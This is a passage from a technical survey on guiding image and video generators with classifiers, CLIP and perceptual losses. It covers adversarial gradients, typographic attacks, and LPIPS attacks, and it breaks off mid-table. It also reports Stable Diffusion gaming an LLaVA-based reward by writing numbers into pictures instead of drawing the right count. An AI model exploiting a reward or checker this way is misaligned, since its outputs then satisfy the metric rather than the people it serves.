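This classifier-free guidance produced the same tradeoff. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps, FID fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at $w=0.3$, then rose to 21.53 at $w=4$. The Inception Score rose throughout, from 82 to 158 to 421. The best FID beat the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier. However, each step ran the denoiser twice. With half as many steps, which made the compute comparable, the best FID was 3.02.

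The experiment shows that a generator can make these gains without any classifier gradient. It doesn't show how classifier guidance makes them, so the gains in Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments could still be partly adversarial.

The method may also rely on a classifier implicitly. If both noise estimates were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of an implied classifier, $p(c\mid x_t) \propto p(x_t\mid c)/p(x_t)$. Ho and Salimans answer that the estimates come from unconstrained networks, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. This rules out a literal gradient attack, but the outputs could still score better with the Inception network than with people. An Inception Score of 421 is well above the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues reported for real photographs, although the two experiments had different setups. The strongly guided images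 also had saturated colors and little variety. A generator seems able to inflate this score without an adversarial pattern, by making every picture an exaggerated example of its category.

*Generative Models* (2026) reports that classifier-free guidance produces markedly better images in practice than classifier guidance. It suggests this is because a classifier can ignore most of its input and still predict the label, whereas a conditional generator has to account for the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues had explained fooling images in much the same way.

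### Why accuracy doesn't constrain gradients

Training a classifier improves the probabilities it outputs, but guidance uses their gradients. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) gives two arguments that a classifier's gradients can change drastically without hurting its accuracy, though only one applies to guidance.

The argument that doesn't apply concerns raw scores. A classifier computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each category and turns the scores into probabilities:

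$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $\exp g(x)$, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each raw score can become anything. This is a serious problem for methods that follow the gradient of a raw score, but not for guidance, which follows the gradient of a log-probability.

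The argument that does apply adds a low, fast ripple to the loss $\ell$, which is the negative log-probability of the correct label. For a single pixel value $x_1$, the rippled loss is

$$\tilde\ell(x) = \ell(x) + \varepsilon\sin(m x_1)$$

Adding a ripple $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss, where $x$ is a pixel value, changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the slope can shift by 10, yet no accuracy test would detect the difference. With such a ripple in each of $D$ pixel values, the slope shifts can total $m\varepsilon D$.

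*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves that, for almost any data in which the label is not certain from the image, there are classifiers whose predictions come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities while their guidance stays wrong or gets worse. Its example uses 50-dimensional data with two labels and multiplies the true probability by $1 + \delta_n\sin(n x_1)$ over part of the space. With $\delta_n = 1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 cut the prediction error, measured as KL divergence, from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, but the mean squared error of the guidance stayed near 0.343. With $\delta_n = 1/\sqrt n$, the guidance error grew from about 4 to about 300, even as the predictions improved.

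They also proved that a small enough prediction error guarantees accurate guidance if the classifier's gradient and curvature stay within limits that the true probabilities also obey. Under these conditions, a prediction error of $\varepsilon^2$ gives a guidance error of at most order $d\varepsilon/\sigma_t^2$, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the number of input values. Halving this bound requires a fourfold reduction in prediction error, and the researchers showed that no faster rate is possible in general. They note that some of their conditions may not hold for typical deep networks. The harmful classifiers in the theorem were constructed for the proof, so whether ordinary training produces anything like them is an empirical question.

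### Guiding with an adversarially trained classifier

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, used adversarial training to try to get better gradients. They trained their own classifier because off-the-shelf robust classifiers aren't trained on the generator's noise. They added a random amount of noise to each ImageNet photograph, at 128 by 128 pixels, and then ran an attack that could change the noisy image by up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance over at most seven steps. They trained the classifier to label the altered images correctly. Each attack stopped as soon as it caused a wrong label, because a full attack on top of heavy noise would have overwhelmed the network early in training.

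The researchers partly motivate their method with the argument about raw scores, which doesn't apply to guidance. The ripple argument is a valid version of the same concern, but adversarial training doesn't strictly rule out ripples either. A ripple of height $\varepsilon$ raises the worst-case loss by at most $\varepsilon$, so the training objective hardly penalizes it. The case for the method is therefore empirical. When the researchers plotted gradients for real photographs, the robust classifier's gradients showed the object more clearly and contained much less noise.

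They then guided Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional generator with each classifier at its best scale. FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the ordinary noise-trained classifier at a scale of 0.5, and 2.85 with the robust one at a scale of 1. Precision rose from 0.78 to 0.82 and recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56, but much of that comes from the difference in scale. At equal scales the robust classifier was slightly better on both, or level:

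| Scale | Ordinary classifier, precision / recall | Robust classifier, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

Bayes' rule gives a guidance scale of 1 only for a generator that isn't conditioned on the label, and calls for no guidance at all if the generator is. Kawar and colleagues found that a scale of 1 worked best and see this as agreeing with theory, but their generator was already conditioned on the label.

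They also argue that the gradients of a robust classifier can't be adversarial to the metrics, because people can recognize the features in them. That is doubtful, since Santurkar and colleagues generated recognizable pictures with their own robust classifier and still suspected that the Inception Score was inflated.

A survey of human raters is better evidence. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images, one image with each classifier, using the same label and starting noise within a pair. They asked raters which image was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier, 32.4% favored the ordinary one, and the rest favored neither. When undecided answers are excluded, most raters preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. People can therefore see at least some of the improvement,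 but it is modest. In a few cases the ordinary classifier gave better lighting, color and focus.

In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) extend robust guidance to flow matching, a newer method that moves noise toward an image along a smooth path. They run real images backward along that path and train a classifier, partly on adversarial examples, to distinguish the results from the generator's own intermediate samples. During generation, the classifier's gradient moves each sample toward the paths that end in real images.

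### Guidance from classifiers trained on clean images

Developers can avoid training a special classifier for every generator by applying an ordinary one to the denoiser's one-step estimate of the clean image. A diffusion model's noising process mixes a clean image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ as $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise grows. Putting in the denoiser's estimate of the noise and solving for the image gives

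$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The classifier scores $\hat x_0$, and the gradient runs back through the classifier and the denoiser to $x_t$, which takes considerably more memory. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal et al., 2023) showed that this works with many kinds of perception model, so one generator can follow a style, a layout or a particular face without new training. The method also repeats each sampling step several times, adding noise back in between, which gives the denoiser more chances to produce a plausible image that follows the guidance.

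The estimate $\hat x_0$ is an average over all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$. If half of them show a bird and half a fish, the classifier receives a blend of the two. Exact guidance would apply the classifier to each possible image and average the results. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that applying the classifier to the average image does not approximate this. The paper suggests viewing the method as plain optimization and proves that, under certain conditions, it reliably lowers the classifier's loss late in sampling.

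Lower loss doesn't guarantee a better picture. In one experiment, an ordinary ResNet-50 guided an ImageNet generator toward "indigo bird", and the loss became low even in a run that failed to produce the bird.

They trace such failures to the classifier's lack of smoothness. Take any loss whose size never exceeds $C$, however jagged it is, and average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Shen and colleagues prove that the averaged loss can't change faster than

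$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma_t^2}}$$

per unit of distance. Training on noisy images pushes a classifier toward such an average, and training on clean images does not. In this sense, guidance from ordinary classifiers is more exposed to adversarial gradients. The limit is about $0.8C$ at $\sigma_t = 1$ but $8C$ at $\sigma_t = 0.1$, so a noise-trained classifier also has less protection toward the end of sampling, when the generator settles the fine detail. The researchers illustrated the difference by following each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps with no diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced something like the target bird, and the ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable.

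One of their two remedies averages the gradient over random transformations $T$ of the estimated image, such as shifts, changes of size or color, and erased patches:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(T(\hat x_0)),\,y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the perception model. Averaging over noisy copies would follow the theory more closely, but images have so many dimensions that the number of copies needed would be impractical. With ten transformations, the ResNet-50's gradient began to show the target's color and shape. The other remedy, Polyak step size, divides the push by the squared size of the gradient, so that large gradients don't cause huge steps and small ones still have an effect.

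Shen and colleagues tested both remedies together. When they guided a face generator with sketches, the distance from the requested sketch was 30.41, compared with 52.15 for universal guidance and 34.21 for FreeDoM, which they had built on. FID improved to 41.26, from 47.20 and 52.18. For text prompts on ImageNet, they guided with one version of CLIP and scored with a larger one, to reduce the credit given to adversarial images. Their method scored 27.7, and the four earlier methods scored between 24.3 and 25.9. CLIP models are related, though, so the larger version's scores are not a fully independent check. The researchers concede that adversarial gradients "cannot be fully eliminated without training".

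Vaeth and colleagues smooth the gradient over time instead. They found that the one-step estimate restored most of their classifier's accuracy on noisy images but left its gradient changing too much between neighboring steps. Their solution keeps a running average $v_k$ of the gradients $g_k$, starting from zero:

$$v_k = 0.99\,v_{k-1} + 0.01\,g_k$$

The first gradient is scaled to 1% of its strength, and the weights add up to about 63% after 100 of the 400 steps. The classifier therefore has little influence while the image is still mostly noise.

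On a dataset of drawn sports balls, guiding toward baseballs raised the share that the classifier labeled as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1%. Because the guiding classifier produced that figure, it can't reveal adversarial images, which fool the classifier without resembling baseballs. FID measured against only real examples of the target category is better evidence, and it fell from 155.2 to 18.5. On small photographs of faces, the same measure reached 13.9, better than the researchers achieved with a noise-trained classifier. On larger faces, it improved by 7.5 points in a test with only 1,024 images. The researchers also describe male faces in that test as slightly altered toward features the classifier labels as female, which may be a smaller change than a user asking for a woman's face would expect.

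*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) introduced DOODL, which scores the finished image instead of a one-step estimate. DOODL runs the whole sampling chain, carries the gradient of the score back to the starting noise, adjusts that noise and repeats. Storing every step would take too much memory, so it uses an invertible sampler, which can recompute each step's input from its output. The perception model receives only finished images, much like those it was trained on, but each adjustment requires a full run of the generator.

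### How much the diffusion model protects

Guidance aims for images with a high value of

$$\log p(x) + w\log p_\phi(y\mid x)$$

so an implausible pattern pays off only if $w$ times its gain in log-probability exceeds its cost in plausibility. The possible gain has a ceiling, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Taking an image from 1% to 100% is worth 4.6 at a scale of 1 and 46 at a scale of 10, and after that the classifier has nothing more to offer. Some of the protection therefore comes from the choice of target. A score with no upper limit would keep rewarding further distortion.

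Protection against adversarial examples seems to be strong when the classifier is trained on noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples, whereas plain gradient ascent on pixels had mostly produced unrecognizable images. Replacing the ordinary classifier with a robust one also improved FID by only 0.12, and the improvement should have been much larger if the ordinary classifier's gradient had been mostly adversarial.

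The protection is much weaker with a classifier trained on clean images. The sampler follows the local slope without checking whether a step has raised the score, and on a jagged function the slope can be enormous even where there is almost nothing to gain. When Vaeth and colleagues applied their clean-trained classifier directly to the noisy images, it threw the sampling so far off course that the generator produced no usable images. The one-step estimate prevents that collapse, but Shen and colleagues still saw occasional misshapen objects from universal guidance and FreeDoM, and they attribute these to adversarial gradients.

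A diffusion model also doesn't prevent unwanted outputs that are plausible. DOODL changes only the starting noise, so all its candidates come from the unaltered generator, which should make crude adversarial patterns harder to reach. But Li and colleagues' latent optimization had the same restriction and still removed much of the motion from edited videos, because a video generator can easily produce a nearly motionless clip.

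## CLIP and vision-language models as targets

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, can score a picture against any text, whereas an ImageNet classifier is limited to a fixed list of categories. A developer can therefore use almost any description as a target.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and both lists have the same length. The score for a text $T$ and an image $I$ is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

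$$s(T,I)=\frac{\langle f_{\text{text}}(T),\,f_{\text{image}}(I)\rangle}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(T)\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}$$

OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million captioned images, in batches of 32,768, according to Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant, training lowers

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

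for every image in the batch, and does the same for every caption across the images. The loss falls when an image scores higher with its own caption than with the other 32,767. This teaches CLIP to rank captions for pictures that somebody has captioned. Nothing in the objective fixes the score of a picture that nobody would caption, such as static, and Nguyen and colleagues had blamed a similar gap for fooling images.

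The embedding also discards most of the picture. Fort and Whitaker (2025) point out in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that a common version of CLIP reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers. Many pictures therefore share almost the same embedding, and those that look like the description can score about the same as those that look like noise. The way the search moves through these pictures determines which kind it produces.

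### Drawing with CLIP and a generator

In 2021, programmers began pairing CLIP with existing image generators to draw pictures from text. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, which had been public since April 2021. VQGAN is a network that stores a picture as a grid of codes and rebuilds the picture from them. The program starts from random codes and measures the distance between CLIP's embeddings of the resulting picture and the text. It then uses the gradient through both networks to adjust the codes and reduce that distance. It repeats this for 400 rounds to produce a finished picture, without changing either network's weights. The method resembles Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 search over a generator's codes, but its target is a sentence instead of a category.

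Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. Two generators trained on captioned images did worse, with minDALL-E averaging 2.7 and the better of two versions of GLIDE averaging 3.3, even though the researchers picked the best of five pictures for each of them. However, the researchers wrote the prompts and told raters to prioritize matching the text over image quality. The ratings are good evidence that people could see what CLIP was scoring, but weak evidence about realism, which wasn't the aim.

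Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, showed what optimizing CLIP's score produces without the safeguards used in VQGAN-CLIP. First they changed a photograph's pixels slightly along the gradient, and got an almost identical photograph with a much higher score. Then they searched the codes of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, for "A photo of a cat", starting from a picture of a dog. The score went up, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colors. Restricting the search to BigGAN's outputs therefore didn't prevent an adversarial solution.

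### Averaging over altered copies

Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's score with an average over randomly altered copies $I'$ of the picture, which they call AugCLIP:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(T,I)=\mathbb{E}_{I'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I)}\big[s(T,I')\big]$$

The alterations $\pi$ recolor the picture, shift it, resize it or erase a patch. With the AugCLIP score, the same search quickly turned the dog into a white cat. Raising AugCLIP also raised the ordinary CLIP score by a similar amount, but raising the ordinary score did not raise AugCLIP.

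A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the gradient from copy $j$, mapped back to the original picture, is $g+n_j$, where $g$ is common to all copies and $n_j$ is specific to copy $j$. Averaging $N$ copies leaves $g$ unchanged and, if the $n_j$ are independent, shrinks the rest to $1/\sqrt N$ of its size, which is almost a sixfold reduction for 32 copies. The shape of a cat's ears survives a shift or a change of color, so it contributes to $g$, while a pattern that depends on exact pixel values mostly does not. Crowson and colleagues averaged over random crops, flips, distortions and noise because they found the gradient from a single picture very noisy. Shen and colleagues later used the same idea for classifier guidance.

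Liu and colleagues measured how well pictures matched their captions by having a retrieval network choose the right caption for each picture from 100 candidates. They ran this test with CLIP and with an older network. The table compares real photographs with pictures from three systems. DM-GAN is one of several generators that their developers trained to do well on the older network, and BigSleep is an earlier program that searches BigGAN's codes with CLIP.

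| Pictures | Correct caption, CLIP | Correct caption, older network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |

Each system scores higher than real photographs on the network it was optimized for and lower on the held-out network. The gap is very large for BigSleep. FuseDream comes close to real photographs on the held-out network, so most of its gain seems to be real, but its 98.5% on CLIP is still higher than the score for real photographs.

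That result isn't due to AugCLIP alone. FuseDream also tries 10,000 random starting codes and blends the best few, and Liu and colleagues show AugCLIP's separate effect only in example pictures. Ganz and Elad measured the effect of altered copies more cleanly. They used *CLIPDraw* (2021), a program that draws with colored curves and adjusts them to raise CLIP's score, to make drawings for 100 prompts with and without altered copies. A larger CLIP model that had no part in the drawing was then used to match each drawing to its prompt. The match was correct for 1% of the drawings made without altered copies, the rate expected from guessing, and for 70% of those made with them. With a second held-out CLIP model, the share rose from 2% to 31%. Related models may share some weaknesses, which could inflate the higher figures, but the drawings made without altered copies clearly failed the test.

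### Changing the network

Ganz and Elad mainly wanted to repair CLIP itself. They started from the trained network, froze the text encoder, and gave the image encoder the same min-max training that makes classifiers robust, with captions in place of categories. The attacker could change an image by at most 1.5 in Euclidean distance, or about 1/255 per pixel value if spread evenly. They kept this limit small because they feared stronger attacks would destroy much of what CLIP had learned, and because they cared more about getting gradients that people could recognize than about robustness. They call the result CLIPAG.

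Replacing CLIP with CLIPAG in the drawing program, with nothing else changed, gave these results:

| Network guiding the drawing | Altered copies | Matched by first held-out CLIP | Matched by second held-out CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | no | 1% | 2% |
| CLIPAG | no | 32% | 19% |
| Ordinary CLIP | yes | 70% | 31% |
| CLIPAG | yes | 72% | 52% |

The network partly caused the poor results, since the same search did much better with a different one. But altering the copies improved ordinary CLIP's results more than adversarial training did, and CLIPAG's results still improved a great deal with the alterations.

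CLIPAG can also produce images without a generator. The method starts from a blurry image chosen to fit the text, then follows CLIPAG's gradient on the pixels, averaged over altered copies of the image. For 100 captions of everyday photographs, the results had an average similarity of 36.8 under a held-out CLIP model, against 33.4 for VQGAN guided by ordinary CLIP and 34.3 for VQGAN guided by CLIPAG. It is a little suspicious that the score rose when the generator was removed. On a larger set of captions, the Fréchet Inception Distance was 42.3, worse than the 27.5 for the first DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE. Ganz and Elad suggest that CLIPAG's tendency toward colorful, artistic pictures explains the poor distance. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes the pictures as often unrealistic, and takes the reliance on altered copies as a sign that the gradient from a single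 view still carries too little information.

### Changing the search

Fort and Whitaker left CLIP as it was and changed how the search represents a picture. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, builds the picture from layers $P_r$ of different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The $\tanh$ keeps pixel values in range. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers at once for 100 steps. Each step averages over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and noise, and over three versions of CLIP.

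Fort and Whitaker compared three stages of the method on one prompt. Plain ascent on pixels gave the usual noise-like pattern. Adding altered copies and three CLIPs brought some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the layers produced a natural-looking picture, with detail spread across coarse and fine scales in about the same proportions as in photographs. Using three CLIPs mattered little, as one was enough. Fort and Whitaker give example pictures but no quality scores, so it is hard to compare the method with CLIPAG.

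They also admit that they lack a full theory of why the layers work. Part of the answer follows from the arithmetic of gradient ascent. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the summed layers, and let the matrix $U_r$ enlarge layer $r$ to full size. One step of size $\eta$ then changes the sum by

$$\eta\sum_r U_rU_r^{\top}g$$

If enlarging a layer copies each value across a square block, each value in the 7 by 7 layer covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. When the gradient is toward brightening the whole block, the 1,024 contributions add up, and this layer alone moves the block 1,024 times as far as plain pixel ascent would. The contributions cancel if the gradient alternates between brighter and darker from pixel to pixel, and only the finest layers respond. Broad shapes therefore form long before fine static.

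The finest layer can represent any picture by itself, so the method excludes no images. It could still produce static that CLIP scores highly, but the search reaches a recognizable picture first. Much of the static therefore seems to result from how the search is done. The choice of CLIP model matters too, because Fort and Whitaker found some versions particularly bad at generating pictures, for no obvious reason. It is unclear how much the result helps someone who fine-tunes a generator, since training then changes the generator's weights instead of a stack of image layers.

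Even with the better search, optimizing against CLIP still produced pictures with the prompt written in them. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker had to add a second text, "Optical Character Recognition", with a negative weight.

### Typographic attacks

CLIP responds to written words much as it responds to the things they name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes internal units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its name. One unit responds to spiders, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. CLIP probably learned this from captions that repeat the words on signs, packages and book covers.

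A typographic attack fools CLIP by putting a misleading word in the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times, which CLIP labels an iPod with 95.5% confidence and a meerkat with 0.2%. OpenAI found that photographs of handwritten words often work too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper. These mistakes are less common when the candidate captions also describe the writing, which suggests that CLIP still detects the object underneath.

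Unlike static, lettering is easy for people to see, and it survives most shifts, crops and color changes, so averaging over altered copies gives little protection. There is also little reason to expect protection from adversarial training with tiny pixel changes, because adding a written word changes the pixels much more.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts of the form "n animals", and the model learned to write numbers in its pictures instead of drawing the right number of animals. This was a typographic attack that arose without an attacker. During training, LLaVA, a network that answers questions about pictures in words, wrote a short description of each picture. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning between two sentences, then compared the description with the prompt. The reward was BERTScore's recall, which is higher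 the more of the prompt the description covers, and no part of it counted the animals.

The lettering only loosely resembled the requested number. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". If LLaVA takes the number in its description from the lettering, the description matches a prompt for six turtles, and the reward goes up.

The form of the reward probably encouraged this. A description that mentions eight turtles already matches most of "six turtles", so nearly all the remaining reward depends on getting the number right. That gain may be small, but the training rescales rewards separately for each prompt, so small differences produce strong updates. Stable Diffusion may also learn to draw rough lettering more easily than exactly six animals. The paper illustrates the failure with examples but doesn't report how often it occurred.

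The same kind of reward worked much better for prompts about what animals were doing. The researchers trained the generator on prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities, such as riding a bike or washing dishes, and its pictures then matched the prompts far more closely. Even the pictures for "a dolphin riding a bike" improved, a scene the original generator had never managed. Nearly all the pictures also became cartoon-like, which nobody had asked for. The researchers suspect either that Stable Diffusion had mostly seen such scenes as illustrations or that LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily.

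### Asking a frozen model many questions

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports more durable results with a general vision-language model. The generator was Wan2.1-1.3B, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment, and the frozen perception model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers prepared 24,252 questions about 5,077 real videos with captions. Each question is about whether the video contains what the caption describes, whether the motion is physically plausible, or whether there are visible defects. Qwen2.5-VL wrote the target answers in advance, each a yes or no followed by an explanation of up to about 50 words.

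During training, the generator makes its own video $v$ from the caption, and the gradient changes its weights to make the prepared answers more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1M\sum_i\sum_t\log p_\phi\big(y_i^{(t)}\mid v,\,v^{\text{ref}},\,q_i,\,y_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

Here $y_i^{(t)}$ is word fragment $t$ of the answer to question $q_i$, $p_\phi$ is the frozen model's probability for it, and $M$ is the total number of fragments. For questions about physics and visual quality, the model also sees the caption's real video $v^{\text{ref}}$. The gradient runs back through the frozen model and the last four of 25 denoising steps.

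The researchers trained the same generator on the same data with other rewards. Two of these rewards, PickScore and VideoAlign, are scorers trained on human preferences. Another run used Qwen2.5-VL, which was asked only whether the video matches the prompt. The scores below are from VBench-2.0, a set of automatic tests of video quality, at the best checkpoint of each run.

| Reward | VBench-2.0 overall | Diversity | Longer training |
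|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.99 | 58.6 | |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 29.5 | Fell early, far below the untrained generator |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 | 52.4 | Improved, then declined |
| Qwen2.5-VL, one question | 53.70 | | Unstable, like VideoAlign |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 64.4 | Stable for about 3,000 steps, then collapsed |

Three runs of Diffusion-DRF averaged 55.44 (standard deviation 0.26), so its lead over VideoAlign is unlikely to be due to chance. VideoAlign performed best after 500 steps and Diffusion-DRF after 1,500, which took about 3.2 times as much compute.

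The researchers suggest that training a general model to predict preferences narrows its understanding and makes it easier to exploit. Their results give this only weak support. The frozen model with one question was about as unstable as VideoAlign. Asking it only about the caption, only about physics or only about visual quality left the generator with scores of 51.8 to 52.5, worse than before training. A smaller frozen model with one billion parameters reached 53.10 with the full method, which is below VideoAlign's score.

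Giving the frozen model a real video that matches the caption and an explanation to score seems to matter more. Without the real videos, the full method scored 53.15, and with real videos that belonged to other captions it scored 53.06. Neither score is distinguishable from the untrained generator's. With matching videos but only yes-or-no answers, it scored 53.30. The large gain appeared only with both the matching video and the explanation, and the same pattern held on a second collection of videos. PickScore and VideoAlign received neither, so the comparison can't show that a frozen general model is a safer target than a scorer trained on preferences.

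Asking several kinds of question helps because questions about the caption largely miss damage to a background the caption doesn't mention. The researchers damaged parts of 200 videos with such captions and measured how much of the gradient fell on the damage. For questions about the caption, damage to the main subject attracted 2.34 times its share of the gradient, but damage to the background attracted only 1.05 times its share, barely more than chance. A generator trained on those questions alone could ruin the background with almost no penalty. For questions about visual quality, the figures were 2.12 for the subject and 2.15 for the background.

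The frozen model is given only ten of each video's 49 frames, so it could easily miss a stutter between them. The vision-language judge in Li and colleagues' experiment had already failed to penalize clips with every second frame held.

Sixteen people compared Diffusion-DRF's videos with the untrained generator's on 200 prompts, judging only how well the videos fit the text. They preferred Diffusion-DRF in 29% of comparisons and the untrained generator in 17%, and rated the rest as ties. No human comparison included PickScore or VideoAlign, so the evidence that Diffusion-DRF resisted exploitation longer than those two comes from VBench-2.0, which relies partly on learned evaluators.

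## LPIPS and other learned perceptual losses

Many generators must reproduce one specific picture rather than any picture that fits a caption. An image compressor must reproduce the original photograph, and a super-resolution network learns to enlarge small pictures by restoring shrunken copies to their originals. Training can then reduce a distance between the output $x$ and the reference image $x_0$.

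The simplest distance between two images is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels, but it matches human judgment poorly. It can be large when a photograph is shifted by one pixel, which hardly changes how it looks, and small when the photograph is visibly blurred. Training a generator on pixel distance also tends to produce blurry images, because when several sharp images would fit the input equally well, their blurry average has the lowest expected error.

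Developers therefore began to compare images by their internal features in an image classifier, usually VGG. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested how well distances between these features agree with human judgments of similarity, and tuned them to agree better. They called the result LPIPS, for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity.

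### From classifier features to a distance

Both images pass through the frozen classifier. At each position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, the classifier produces a list of activations, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, which gives $\hat y^l_{hw}$ for one image and $\hat y^l_{0hw}$ for the other, and compares the two:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\big\rVert_2^2$$

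$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ holds one learned weight per channel. The VGG version uses five layers and has 1,472 of these weights, which are the only parameters the tuning changes.

To set the weights in LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgments. Participants saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. Some distortions were ordinary, such as noise, blur, warping and compression. Others came from 96 small networks trained to repair damaged images. A second set of patches, used only for testing, came from real programs for super-resolution, deblurring, colorization and creating in-between video frames.

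People agree with one another only 73.9% of the time on this test. Pixel distance matches their judgments 63.2% of the time, and SSIM, an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, matches them 63.1% of the time. Three classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before tuning, and tuning added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real programs. Most of the agreement therefore comes from features the classifiers had learned for another purpose. Retraining a whole classifier on the judgments improved its results on the artificial distortions but worsened them on the outputs of real programs.

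None of the patches came from a search for images that LPIPS scores incorrectly, so these percentages are weak evidence of how LPIPS behaves when a generator is optimized against it.

### Images that LPIPS misjudges

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen ran such a search in *E-LPIPS* (2019). Their first attack starts from a photograph $a$ and pulls it toward an unrelated photograph $b$, while keeping the LPIPS distance from $a$ small:

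$$\min_x \lVert x-b\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to the LPIPS distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of it. On average over 30 photographs, the attack moved the picture 16.2 times as far in pixel distance as the noise had. The results looked very different from the originals, but were no further from them in LPIPS distance than the noisy copies were.

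The second attack looks for the largest LPIPS distance that a small pixel change can cause. Changes that were hard to see produced distances averaging 3.12 times the typical distance between two different photographs in the set.

Both results follow from the shape of the distance around the reference. The distance is zero at $x_0$ and can't go lower, so for a small change $v$ it is approximately

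$$d(x_0,x_0+v)\approx\tfrac12 v^{\top}Hv$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the distance rises in each direction. On small images, Kettunen and colleagues found that the steepest direction had about 112 million times the curvature of the flattest. Taking the square root, a change along the flattest direction can be roughly 10,600 times as large as one along the steepest before LPIPS registers the same distance. The first attack exploits flat directions and the second exploits steep ones.

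The flat directions are the main danger when training a generator to lower LPIPS, because an image can change along them until it looks wrong while its LPIPS distance from the reference stays small. Along steep directions, LPIPS penalizes images that look fine. This can disrupt training, but the generator can't lower its loss by producing those images.

Most later work measures the second kind of error. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 of the patch comparisons on which all participants had agreed. They tried to alter the version that people found closer so that the metric ranked it as further away. One attack used the metric's gradients and could change each pixel value by at most about 4 brightness levels out of 255. A second used only the metric's scores and could change just one pixel. The table shows how many of the metric's correct judgments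 each attack reversed. DISTS also uses classifier features but compares their statistics over the whole image instead of position by position.

| Metric, as reported by Ghildyal and Liu | Gradient attack | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
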